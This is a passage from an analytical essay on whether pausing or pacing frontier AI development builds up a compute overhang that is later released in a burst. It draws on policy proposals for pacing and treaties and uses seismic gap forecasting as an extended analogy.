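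The number of missing chips could be large. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If chip makers stopped expanding and delivered only as much computing power in each year of a two-year pause as in the year before the pause, the stock would grow about 2.4-fold instead of fourfold as in the invented example. The catch-up fraction would fall from one half to a little under two fifths. The example's yearly doubling therefore requires chip sales to keep rising while the most demanding use of the chips is illegal.

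Demand for chips might well keep rising for a while during a pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements for social media. A ban on frontier training would leave that demand in place, along with the demand for running existing models. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers would quickly take up any chips that a pause freed. After the pause, developers would have to take those chips back from paying work before using them for training.

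### Steps that developers must take in order

More chips and researchers do not help much where one step has to wait for the result of another. AI Impacts gives the example of a training run of 10²⁸ calculations, which would go better if the developer had done a run a tenth of that size a year earlier. A long pause prevents those intermediate runs. Once it ended, developers could attempt a very large run immediately, but they would be more likely to waste part of it. They could instead do the intermediate runs first, which would slow them down.

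Research has a similar limit. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory owner who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams may discover the same thing. If a stock of people and machines would have taken two years to produce a set of discoveries, a stock four times as large will not necessarily produce them in six months.

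Some algorithmic improvements are also hard to assess without large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. *C* and *A* are therefore not fully independent, and methods that look modest in small tests during a pause could give much larger gains once big runs resume. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many other methods that work at small scale but disappoint at large scale. After a pause, researchers would have accumulated ideas of both kinds and would need time and computing power to sort them.

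### The case for a fast release

Developers can use chips already running in data centres without waiting for construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at almost nothing for renting a modest number of chips, about half a year for buying tens of thousands, one to three years for a large data centre, and four or five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. If construction continued during a pause, that wait would already be over when developers resumed. They could also rent capacity from the half of the market they do not use now, although that reserve exists with or without a pause.

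Published ideas are available to everybody at once, and developers could spend the pause planning what to train first. Other technologies have spread quickly when the things they depended on were already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly became a household name because offices and homes already had computers, many of them with modems. AI Impacts also presents a reason to expect more stored growth in AI than in most fields. Progress in a typical technology is limited by research into that technology, which a pause stops, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

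Spending could also rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors who had missed several years of opportunities might fund a very large first training run. However, Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns from each step before funding the next. Anthropic's spending grew while each new model was earning revenue. After a pause, investors would have no recent frontier model to help them judge a much larger one.

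The stored chips would probably produce results faster than the untested methods. In the invented example, chips account for a factor of four in the stored ninefold gain. If developers used all the chips within six months but needed longer for the methods, effective compute would grow at least 12-fold in those six months, instead of 27-fold. The growth rate would still be a little more than twice the ordinary one.

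### What a burst does to the time for safety work

A burst matters to safety researchers mainly because it takes time away from them. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI becomes dangerous when effective compute is 81 times today's level. Without a pause, developers reach that level after two years. With a two-year pause and a six-month release, they reach 27 times today's level after two and a half years and 81 times after three. The pause postpones the danger by a year, but the last ninefold increase, from 9 to 81 times today's level, takes eight months instead of twelve.

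The result depends on where the danger lies, as the table shows for the same pause and the same release.

| Danger point (multiple of today's effective compute) | Reached without a pause | Reached with the pause | Time for the last ninefold stretch (12 months without a pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Month 12 | Month 28 | 4 months |
| 27 | Month 18 | Month 30 | 4 months |
| 81 | Month 24 | Month 36 | 8 months |
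| 243 | Month 30 | Month 42 | 12 months |

If the danger point is close, the whole final approach falls within the burst, and researchers lose two thirds of the time they would have had for it. If the danger point is at 243 times today's level, they lose none, because the burst ends before the final approach begins. At 81 times, the pause adds 24 months at today's level, but the burst then removes eight months from the first ninefold stretch and four from the last. If only months in the last stretch are worth more than months now, the pause does harm when each is worth more than four of today's. At 27 times, that threshold falls to two and a half.

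The delay matters more than the compression when researchers can do useful work with today's models, or when the danger is far enough off that the burst will have passed. If the danger is near and the last months before it are worth several times as much as months now, the compression matters more. But a near danger also makes the delay most valuable to anyone who doubts that the world is ready. The essay on bottlenecks points out that a pause most clearly gains time when AI would otherwise have become dangerous before the pause was due to end.

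*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds a test of speed. People who fear an overhang usually expect most of the useful safety work to happen in the last year or two before superintelligence. The essay concludes that they lose much of that time only if developers use up the overhang in months, or a year at most, which its author thinks unlikely. The test is a little too lenient, because ordinary growth may continue during the release. In the invented example, a two-year release still shortens each ninefold stretch from twelve months to eight while it lasts. If the danger point is 81, the last ninefold stretch before it therefore takes eight months, the same as with the six-month release, although developers reach the danger point four months later.

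Moving through the dangerous capability levels more quickly could even reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, which starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers that chance by almost five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. Developers wait while their models are still fairly harmless, then spend less time running dangerous ones. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13, when the models kept running are already dangerous. The benefit depends on the assumption that the risk from advancing is determined by how far capability moves, not how fast. If rapid advances are disproportionately risky, as people worried about an overhang believe, the faster progress after a pause could add more risk than the shorter exposure removes.

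### Whether safety work needs the strongest models

Much of the disagreement is about how much more a month near the danger is worth than an earlier one. AI Impacts adds to the usual reasons for valuing the later month highly that researchers would by then know better what powerful systems look like. In support, Gloor imagines that somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years early. Safety researchers would then have had a realistic system to work on for all that time, and the world might now be better prepared.

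Gloor nevertheless favours restrictions soon. GPT-3 may have been an unusually informative step because it confirmed which kind of system to study, and researchers may learn less from later ones. Gloor also expects AI to speed up the easier parts of safety research more than the hardest ones. A developer can't pause at the most instructive moment, since algorithms keep improving even when training runs stay the same size. Gloor therefore thinks developers have to slow down before they can recognise the brink if they are to have more time near it. However, Gloor guesses that most safety researchers would expect stronger models to make their work easier or more valuable, though they would disagree about how much.

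Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in a model where developers shift their research computing to safety and then return to their old pace, with no burst. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results carry over to later models, the best time to pause is at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. The start is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end, an idea Gan takes from Bostrom. Waiting helps appreciably only if, in addition, half of what researchers know stops applying as models grow stronger. The best date then moves to the tenth month, and the remaining chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent instead of 30. So even if stronger models are better to study, an early pause can still be the better choice, provided that most of what researchers learn from today's models holds for their successors.

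## How the design and the ending of a pause change what builds up

A ban on models more capable than today's prevents developers from using new chips or better algorithms to build a stronger model, so both pile up. If the law instead bans training runs larger than today's, developers can still use each better algorithm at once in a run of the permitted size, and mainly the chips pile up. In the invented two-year example, the capability ban stores a ninefold jump in effective compute, while a size limit would store only the fourfold growth in computing power. Developers could reach the same level after either pause, but under the size limit they would have made part of the gain gradually during the pause.

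Restrictions on other inputs change the stock again.

| Restriction | What keeps growing | What developers could release at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more capable models | Chips and algorithms | Both |
| Limit on the size of training runs | Chips and algorithms | Chips, plus methods that pay off only in large runs |
| Cap on the share of chips doing capabilities research | Chips, and algorithms more slowly | Chips that had been doing other work |
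| Limit on chip production | Algorithms | Little at first, since new factories take years to build |
| Limits on both training and algorithmic research | Chips, unless the limits also cover production | Chips, but few new methods |

Most of the 2026 proposals were for pacing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Developing these tools would not restrain any company, so it would not create an overhang by itself. The signatories also said that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. A restriction that solved this problem would bind all the leading companies, so they would all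 be released at once when it ended.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still thinks that halting and then restarting would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because it lets governments choose the speed, but complains that nobody has said what it would mean in practice.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had offered four answers within days of the letter. The simplest is a temporary pause. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, so even a pause would leave no chips idle. A longer-lasting rule might reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish. A third option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. The most ambitious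 option limits the risk itself, for example to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

### Chips that change jobs

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turns the idea of reserved shares into a detailed plan. Companies would log every job their chips run, classify each as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. An outside auditor would check these verified compute allocation disclosures. Capabilities research covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any use of AI models to help with either.

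On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks and estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the rules by using chips that nobody monitors.

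In the plan's illustration, a company uses about two thirds of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Pacing cuts the research share to 20 per cent and raises the customer share to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

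The plan takes no chips away from anyone. If the cap ended, a company could go from 15 per cent back to 66 per cent and multiply its research computing by 4.4 without waiting for a delivery. The effect on research would be smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

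If labour stays the same, 4.4 times the compute nearly doubles the pace. Once AI models do most of the labour, they also run on the capped chips, so the same increase in compute multiplies the pace by a factor approaching 4.4.

Lifting the cap only undoes the slowdown it caused. A burst beyond full speed would come from chips that arrived while the cap was in force. Suppose the company's total stock grows 3.3-fold during the year of delay, as the world's has been. If the cap stays in force, the company enters the most dangerous stretch with about three quarters of the research computing it would have had without pacing. If the cap ends then, the company has 3.3 times as much as it would have had without pacing and, with the same labour, moves about 1.7 times as fast. Larsen and Dean's plan therefore depends heavily on what replaces it after the year it gains.

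Serving customers would make it somewhat harder for companies to switch chips back to research quickly. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply, so a company would have to turn customers away to get the reallocated chips back. But a cap affects only companies that would rather use the chips for research, and they would presumably take them back when they could.

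Parrack (2026) sees such a reserve as an advantage in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the United States can safely slow its research because its real lead over China is in computing power. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but its research is only a few months ahead. Chips that a government could quickly redirect add to the risk of a sudden burst of progress, but they also help protect against a rival.

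Regulators could also expand safety research without slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers. Capability milestones arrive on the same dates, so no overhang builds up. With a moderate limit on what customers may lose, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, within a percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. If that is even roughly right, much of the benefit of reallocation comes from the extra safety work and carries no risk of a later jump.

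### A wait that adds up and a delay that washes out

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation to slow it. The proposal includes a speed limit that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and is also delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

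These two voluntary steps have very different effects in the AI Futures Project's simulations. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the delay. The company would recover about 94 per cent of the lost time, close to the full catch-up that people worried about an overhang expect.

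By contrast, a waiting period for each new model could delay superintelligence by more than twice the length of the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay. They consider these delays disappointingly short, which they say is because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The delays are longer than the waits because the rule applies again to each new model and so slows the work that produces the next one, whereas a late training run leaves the rest of the company working as usual.

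Both results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that a narrow pause stores the most relative to what it delays. A waiting period stores very little, because if a government repealed a 60-day rule, developers would gain only the immediate use of models up to 60 days newer than the ones they had been using.

Lifland would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

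### Ideas are harder to hold back than chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), restricts the most. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some existing models needed more than the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones and monitor what they do, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems. Tracking chips does not stop companies from making them, so the monitored stock could still grow.

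The treaty also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognise that a fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI as algorithms and data improve.

Limits on algorithm research are the hardest part of a pause to enforce. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that governments can monitor and prevent such research much less easily than access to chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restraint can do more, at least for people who know the latest methods. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this could seriously shorten the life of an agreement between countries that distrust each other. The essay also lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, though Carlsmith still wants governments to build the capacity for it.

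What builds up during a pause depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. If the other 1 per cent stayed hidden and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the hidden chips could do after a little over four years what all the world's chips could do at the start. If restrictions on research reduced the gain to 1.5 times a year, this would take more than eleven years.

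AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal, deals with this leakage in nearly the opposite way. Under its Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and companies in many countries advance slowly together, reaching superintelligence only in 2040. A hidden project would have to outpace open projects that have far more chips, whereas under a complete halt it would eventually overtake everyone by continuing to work.

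Under Plan A, the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes these chips as fuel for a much faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapses. How much this matters depends on how likely extinction would have been without the deal. If it was almost certain, a faster explosion makes things little worse. If the risk was only 10 per cent, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

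Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. America might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Chips might also be designed to stop working unless the rival government kept sending them an encrypted message to continue. Either method would eliminate most of the hardware built since the deal, but a decade of published research would remain, making the surviving chips far more useful than they were in 2029.

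### How a pause ends

Developers who know when a ban will end can order chips, raise money and plan training runs to start that day, which makes both a large build-up and a fast release more likely. If the ban were repealed suddenly, they would have whatever chips had accumulated but would not have prepared, and they would need time to bring back investors and staff.

Regulators could instead raise a ceiling on capability step by step. This would use up the stock only if the ceiling rose faster than AI ordinarily progresses. In the two-year example, the capability ban stores one year of ordinary progress. A ceiling that rose at one and a half times the ordinary rate would release that year's worth over two years. If the ceiling rose at the ordinary rate, there would be no burst, but the stock would never shrink and would remain available to anyone who broke the rules. The same is true of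 a ban with no end date, for as long as it holds.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts doubts that a pause would end cleanly, arguing in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* that governments find it easier to pass restrictions than to repeal them. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists and has the advantage of defending the status quo, while the industry has less money to oppose it.

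Governments that do lift a ban often keep part of it. The National Academy of Sciences imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced it after the Asilomar conference the following year. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the field is still more tightly regulated than before the moratorium. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a longer-lasting example, describing how surprised someone in 1978 would have been to learn that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023.

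A ban that people expect to last also reduces what builds up, because it drives away investors and recruits. Heninger expects the money to return sooner than the people.

A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* objected that an international AI pause would end differently. Each country would look for ways around it, as the naval powers did under the Washington treaty between the world wars. Eventually one would come close to a decisive advantage, and the others would have to resume immediately or lose. They would then be working as fast as they could, perhaps in wartime, with better chips than before. Another commenter replied that nuclear-armed powers would not dare to break such a treaty. A third answered that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention without starting a nuclear war.

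Heninger's examples come mostly from restrictions within one country, where the people who want to keep a ban can outvote or outlast those who want to end it. A treaty between rivals lacks this protection because one government can wreck it. A national ban is also exposed to events abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even an agreement between the two countries would hold off the next competitor for only a couple of years unless they enforced it worldwide. Parrack warns that China could also take much of the American lead overnight by stealing models or copying their methods.

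Heninger and Carlsmith give reasons to expect opposite changes in a pause's hazard rate as it ages. The rate falls if supporters become entrenched and the industry weakens, but rises if hidden chips become more useful every year. It would probably fall under a national ban with no strong foreign competitor and rise under a treaty between rivals. A sudden breakdown of such a treaty would therefore tend to be most likely when the accumulated stocks were largest.

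## Forecasts from time since the last earthquake, tested against later earthquakes

A seismic gap is a stretch of an active fault that has not had a large earthquake for a long time. According to the seismic gap hypothesis, the hazard on such a stretch is low just after a large earthquake and grows until the next one, much as it does in the early part of a renewal model. The hypothesis is about timing, so it bears mainly on when a pause might collapse. Seismologists published gap forecasts for most of the Pacific rim and then counted the earthquakes that followed, which tested the hypothesis more directly than most versions of the stored-pressure idea have been tested.

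The hypothesis is older than plate tectonics. The geologist G. K. Gilbert suggested in 1884 that a large earthquake would make others less likely, and Reid proposed in 1910 that seismologists could roughly predict the date of the next one. Once geologists accepted that the plates move steadily, the reasoning seemed almost unavoidable. Every part of a plate boundary has to match the plates' motion in the long run, so the parts that have gone longest without a large earthquake should be the next to have one.

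### A map in six colours

In 1979 McCann and colleagues divided the plate boundaries around the Pacific into 125 zones and coloured them by their potential for large earthquakes over the next few decades. Three colours depended on the time since the last large earthquake: red for the highest potential, orange for the next and green for the lowest. The other three colours marked zones with poor records or unusual plate motion. The map forecast the places and sizes of earthquakes, but McCann and colleagues did not claim to predict their dates.

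In *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) checked the map after ten years and more than 40 large earthquakes. Contrary to the forecast, places with recent earthquakes had more than their usual share of new ones, and the long-quiet stretches had mostly stayed quiet. In *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003) repeated the test with data from June 1978 to the end of 1998. They used a computer to assign each shallow earthquake of magnitude 7 or more to a zone. The table gives ranges because they used three measures of magnitude.

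| Colour in 1979 | Zones | Zones with an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more | Average share | Share at magnitude 7.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (highest potential) | 17 | 4–5 | 28% | 10% |
| Orange | 34 | 15–19 | 52% | 23% |
| Green (lowest potential) | 36 | 14–18 | 44% | 26% |

About 48 per cent of the orange and green zones combined had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. The red zones were slightly larger on average than the others, so their size does not explain the shortfall.

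Luck might explain why only five of the 17 red zones had an earthquake. If each red zone had the same 48 per cent chance as the other zones, five or fewer would have an earthquake about one time in ten, which is not rare enough to show that red zones are safer. The result is much less likely if the gap hypothesis is true and red zones are more dangerous. McCann and colleagues had not said how much more dangerous, so Rong and colleagues tried two values. If red zones were one and a half times as likely as the others to have an earthquake, the chance of five or fewer was about 3 in 10,000. If they were twice as likely, it was less than one in ten trillion.

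Counting every earthquake, not just the first in each zone, made the red zones look quieter than the rest with 99.6 per cent confidence. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats earthquakes as independent when they come in clusters. One orange zone in the Philippines had three in two weeks in 1995. The count of zones with at least one earthquake ignores such repeats, so it is more reliable evidence.

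Stuart Nishenko and Lynn Sykes, who had both worked on the map, replied to the first test in 1993. According to Rong and colleagues, the exchange was mostly about how to read the forecast and which earthquakes to count. Nishenko and Sykes held that the forecast was for magnitude 7.5 and above, although the 1979 paper had said 7. The forecast still failed at the higher threshold, because only one or two red zones had a qualifying earthquake. That result had a 2 per cent chance if red zones were one and a half times as dangerous as the others, and a 0.1 per cent chance if they were twice as dangerous. But with so few earthquakes left, the data no longer showed that red zones were quieter than the others.

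The ranking failed, but an individual fault might still become more likely to break as time passes since its last earthquake. Some faults break much less often than others, and a zone that has been quiet for a century is likely to be one of those. On a hypothetical coast, half the zones have an earthquake exactly every 50 years and the other half exactly every 300. Every zone that has been quiet for more than a century belongs to the slow half, and only 10 per cent of these will break in the next 20 years, compared with 30 per cent of the remaining zones. Ranking by elapsed time fails badly here even though each zone's earthquakes are perfectly regular. The same bias probably affects bans on technology. The ones that have lasted longest may be those that hardly anyone wanted to break, so their survival is weak evidence about whether the pressure on any particular ban grows.

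### A probability for each zone

Nishenko avoided this problem in a new forecast, published in its final form in 1991, by comparing the time since each zone's last earthquake with that zone's usual interval. He assumed that each stretch of plate boundary breaks repeatedly in a characteristic earthquake of roughly the same size. He estimated its magnitude and average interval from historical records, geological traces and the time-predictable model, then used a lognormal distribution to calculate the chance of such an earthquake in the 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989. The ten-year probabilities ranged from under 1 per cent to 93 per cent.

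*New Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1995) tested the first five years of the forecast, which implied 9.2 characteristic earthquakes, and found that two occurred. Rong and colleagues tested it again after ten years. The probabilities for 98 zones added up to 17.5 zones with a qualifying earthquake, and five had one. For comparison, their Poisson model implied 3.3. For that model, they took each zone's rate from a smoothed map of earthquakes between 1977 and 1988, assuming that active places would stay active.

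The count of five is somewhat unreliable. Rong and colleagues used two earthquake catalogues, and each gave five filled zones, but only two of the zones were the same, because small differences in measured magnitude or location decided whether an earthquake qualified. A good test therefore has to use more than the total number of filled zones.

### The number, likelihood and ratio tests

Rong and colleagues used three tests that Jackson had explained at a 1995 colloquium, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*. All three rely on simulated decades. For each zone, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the zone as filled if the number is below the zone's forecast probability. Repeating this 100,000 times shows the range of outcomes to expect if the forecast is right.

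The number test (N test) compares the real total of filled zones with the totals in simulated decades. A forecast fails if the real total is lower or higher than nearly all the simulated ones. Nishenko's forecast failed because only five zones filled, and nearly all the decades simulated from his probabilities had more.

The likelihood test (L test) also takes account of which zones filled. It multiplies the probability of what happened in every zone, *p* for a filled zone and 1 − *p* for an empty one, and takes the logarithm:

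*L* = Σ [*c* log *p* + (1 − *c*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *c* is 1 if the zone filled and 0 if it did not. For instance, take three zones with forecast probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only the first fills, the product is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.378. If only the third fills, it is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.028. A forecast fails if the real score is lower than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. On its own, this test is lenient towards forecasts of too many earthquakes. Most zones have probabilities below one half, so a decade in which little happens gets a good score.

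The ratio test (R test) compares two forecasts by subtracting one log-likelihood from the other. If a rival forecast gives each of the three zones a probability of 0.2, its likelihood is 0.128 whichever single zone fills. The first forecast's likelihood is about three times higher than the rival's if only the first zone fills, and between four and five times lower if only the third does. For the real decade, the logarithm of the ratio of Nishenko's likelihood to the Poisson model's was −16 in one catalogue and −11 in the other. The Poisson model had therefore given the actual outcome at least tens of thousands of times more probability than Nishenko's forecast had.

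A characteristic magnitude is an estimate, so Rong and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with a threshold half a unit lower, which also counts earthquakes with less than a fifth of the energy. The number of filled zones rose to 12 or 13, depending on the catalogue, and the number expected under the Poisson model rose to 10.

| Test | Nishenko, full magnitude | Poisson, full magnitude | Nishenko, half a unit lower | Poisson, half a unit lower |
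|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Likelihood | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Likelihood ratio | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Lowering the threshold made the total number of earthquakes consistent with the forecast, but the extra earthquakes did not occur where Nishenko had forecast high probabilities. Kagan and Jackson had tried several thresholds on the first five years and found none at which the forecast passed both the number test and the ratio test.

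### Why the forecasts failed

Much of the excess came from how Nishenko estimated the intervals between earthquakes. He made forecasts for some zones because they had had two or more earthquakes in earlier centuries. Kagan and Jackson pointed out that this selects zones that happened to be active. He also left out the quiet time before the first recorded earthquake and after the last. If a zone had earthquakes in 1850 and 1890 and none by 1989, its only complete interval is 40 years, but the 99 quiet years since 1890 suggest that its earthquakes are usually much further apart.

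The assumption of characteristic earthquakes also made the forecast less accurate. Earthquakes in these zones followed the usual Gutenberg–Richter distribution of sizes, in which earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Smaller and larger earthquakes therefore accounted for slip that the forecast had assigned to characteristic ones. Rong and colleagues add that some faults slip without any earthquake, by an amount that is poorly known, and that distant earthquakes can change the strain on a fault. All of these make it harder to estimate how much strain a fault has stored or when it will reach its limit.

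A more basic problem is that large earthquakes cluster. Kagan and Jackson also examined pairs of neighbouring shallow earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more from 1976 to 1998, and the most common interval between them was close to zero. But the Brownian model sets the hazard rate to zero immediately after an earthquake. Rong and colleagues call that "dangerously misleading" for the public, even if it is debatable whether the second earthquake breaks the same piece of fault. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) likewise objects that gap forecasts give people near a recent rupture a false sense of safety.

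Rong and colleagues state that they challenge regular recurrence and the idea that one large earthquake deters the next, but not elastic rebound, the theory that earthquakes come from stored strain. They point out that Reid left the prediction out of his 1911 paper on elastic rebound. They also did not regard the Poisson model as proven. It beat the gap forecast but failed a test at the lower threshold, and they thought a model with clustering explained Pacific earthquakes better than either.

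### Defences of the gap

The most persuasive defence is based on which part of a fault moved. In the mid-1990s, four earthquakes just below or around magnitude 8 struck areas where larger ones had occurred only 10 to 30 years earlier. UC Santa Cruz's *Recent Quakes Don’t Appear To Violate Seismic Gap Hypothesis* reports that the seismologist Susan Schwartz compared the slip in each pair. In three of the four cases, in the Kuril Islands, the Solomon Islands and northern Honshu, the later earthquake broke patches that had moved little in the earlier one. Patches that had slipped a lot did not break again, as elastic rebound would suggest.

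This supports the physical theory more than the forecasts. Rong and colleagues' lists place the Kuril and Honshu earthquakes in zones to which Nishenko had given a chance of 1 per cent or less for the decade. He had assumed that the last great earthquake in each zone released all the stored strain, but parts of those zones still held some. Schwartz accepted that the hypothesis may be difficult to use because it needs so much detail.

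Nishenko revisited the question three decades after his forecast. Lay and Nishenko (2022) argue in *Updated concepts of seismic gaps and asperities to assess great earthquake hazard* that the early tests were flawed because they included smaller earthquakes, which can break neighbouring patches of a fault without breaking the same patch twice. They limit the hypothesis to earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and above on subduction faults, where one plate slides under another. In the past 50 years, almost all such earthquakes struck where strain had been building for several decades. Lay and Nishenko have also stopped using fixed zones. The magnitude 8.8 Chilean earthquake of 2010 broke the whole zone of a 1928 earthquake and most of the zone of an 1835 one.

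"Almost all" is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a stretch of fault has a very large earthquake every 150 years on average, the Poisson model also puts 82 per cent of them after at least 30 quiet years. The record Lay and Nishenko describe may be better than that, but to tell, one would need to know how much of the world's subduction faults had been quiet for as long and stayed quiet. Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, had already complained that large earthquakes occur both inside and outside known gaps, and that nobody had put the revised gap theories in a rigorously testable form.

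The two sides may be describing different aspects of the same faults. *Including stress relaxation in point-process model for seismic occurrence* (2023) discusses a simulated fault on which the rate of earthquakes is highest just after a large one, but large earthquakes still usually occur in gaps. A map of gaps could then help forecast where the next great earthquake will occur, even if it can't help forecast when.

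### Myanmar, March 2025

On 28 March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake near Mandalay, Myanmar, killed more than 5,000 people. It broke the Sagaing Fault, including a section about 220 kilometres long that had been quiet since 1839 and that seismologists had already identified as a gap. They were right about the location, but the rupture extended beyond the gap. According to Li, Jónsson and colleagues (2025), in *Seismic gap breached by the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay (Myanmar) earthquake*, it began near the northern end, ran through the whole gap and continued for another 160 kilometres, for a total of about 460 kilometres.

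The southern extension had last broken around 1930. Li and colleagues think it had reloaded since then, or that the earlier earthquakes had left some strain behind. In their simulations with the same stress on the fault, a rupture that began 213 kilometres from the gap's southern edge broke through it, while one that began 66 kilometres away stopped there. Thorne Lay, quoted in the Seismological Society of America's *First Analyses of Myanmar Earthquake Conclude Fault Ruptured at Supershear Velocity* (2025), is more cautious about the overlap, since nobody knows exactly where the older earthquakes slipped. He still does not expect the central section to fail again until strain has rebuilt for a long time.

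Li and colleagues conclude that the dimensions of a gap may not reflect the magnitude of the coming earthquake. This matters for the overhang argument because that argument is also about size. However, their simulations support the conclusion less strongly for magnitude than for rupture length. A simulated rupture that stopped at the southern edge of the gap still reached magnitude 7.66, compared with 7.73 for the simulation that best matched the real earthquake. Most of the slip was in or near the gap, and the gap's length was a fair guide to the earthquake's total size, though a poor one to how far the damage would reach.

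One filled gap is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a prediction can come true by chance. Jackson's example is a prediction that an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike in or around California within a year, which would come true by chance 78 per cent of the time. Strong earthquakes are also concentrated in a small part of the map, where even random alarms would often succeed. This makes it less impressive that one method he discusses apparently predicted 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms that covered only a fifth of the available space and time. Earthquakes cluster in time as well, and *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) shows that if a test assumes they do not, simple schemes such as automatically raising an alarm after an earthquake can look far better than chance.

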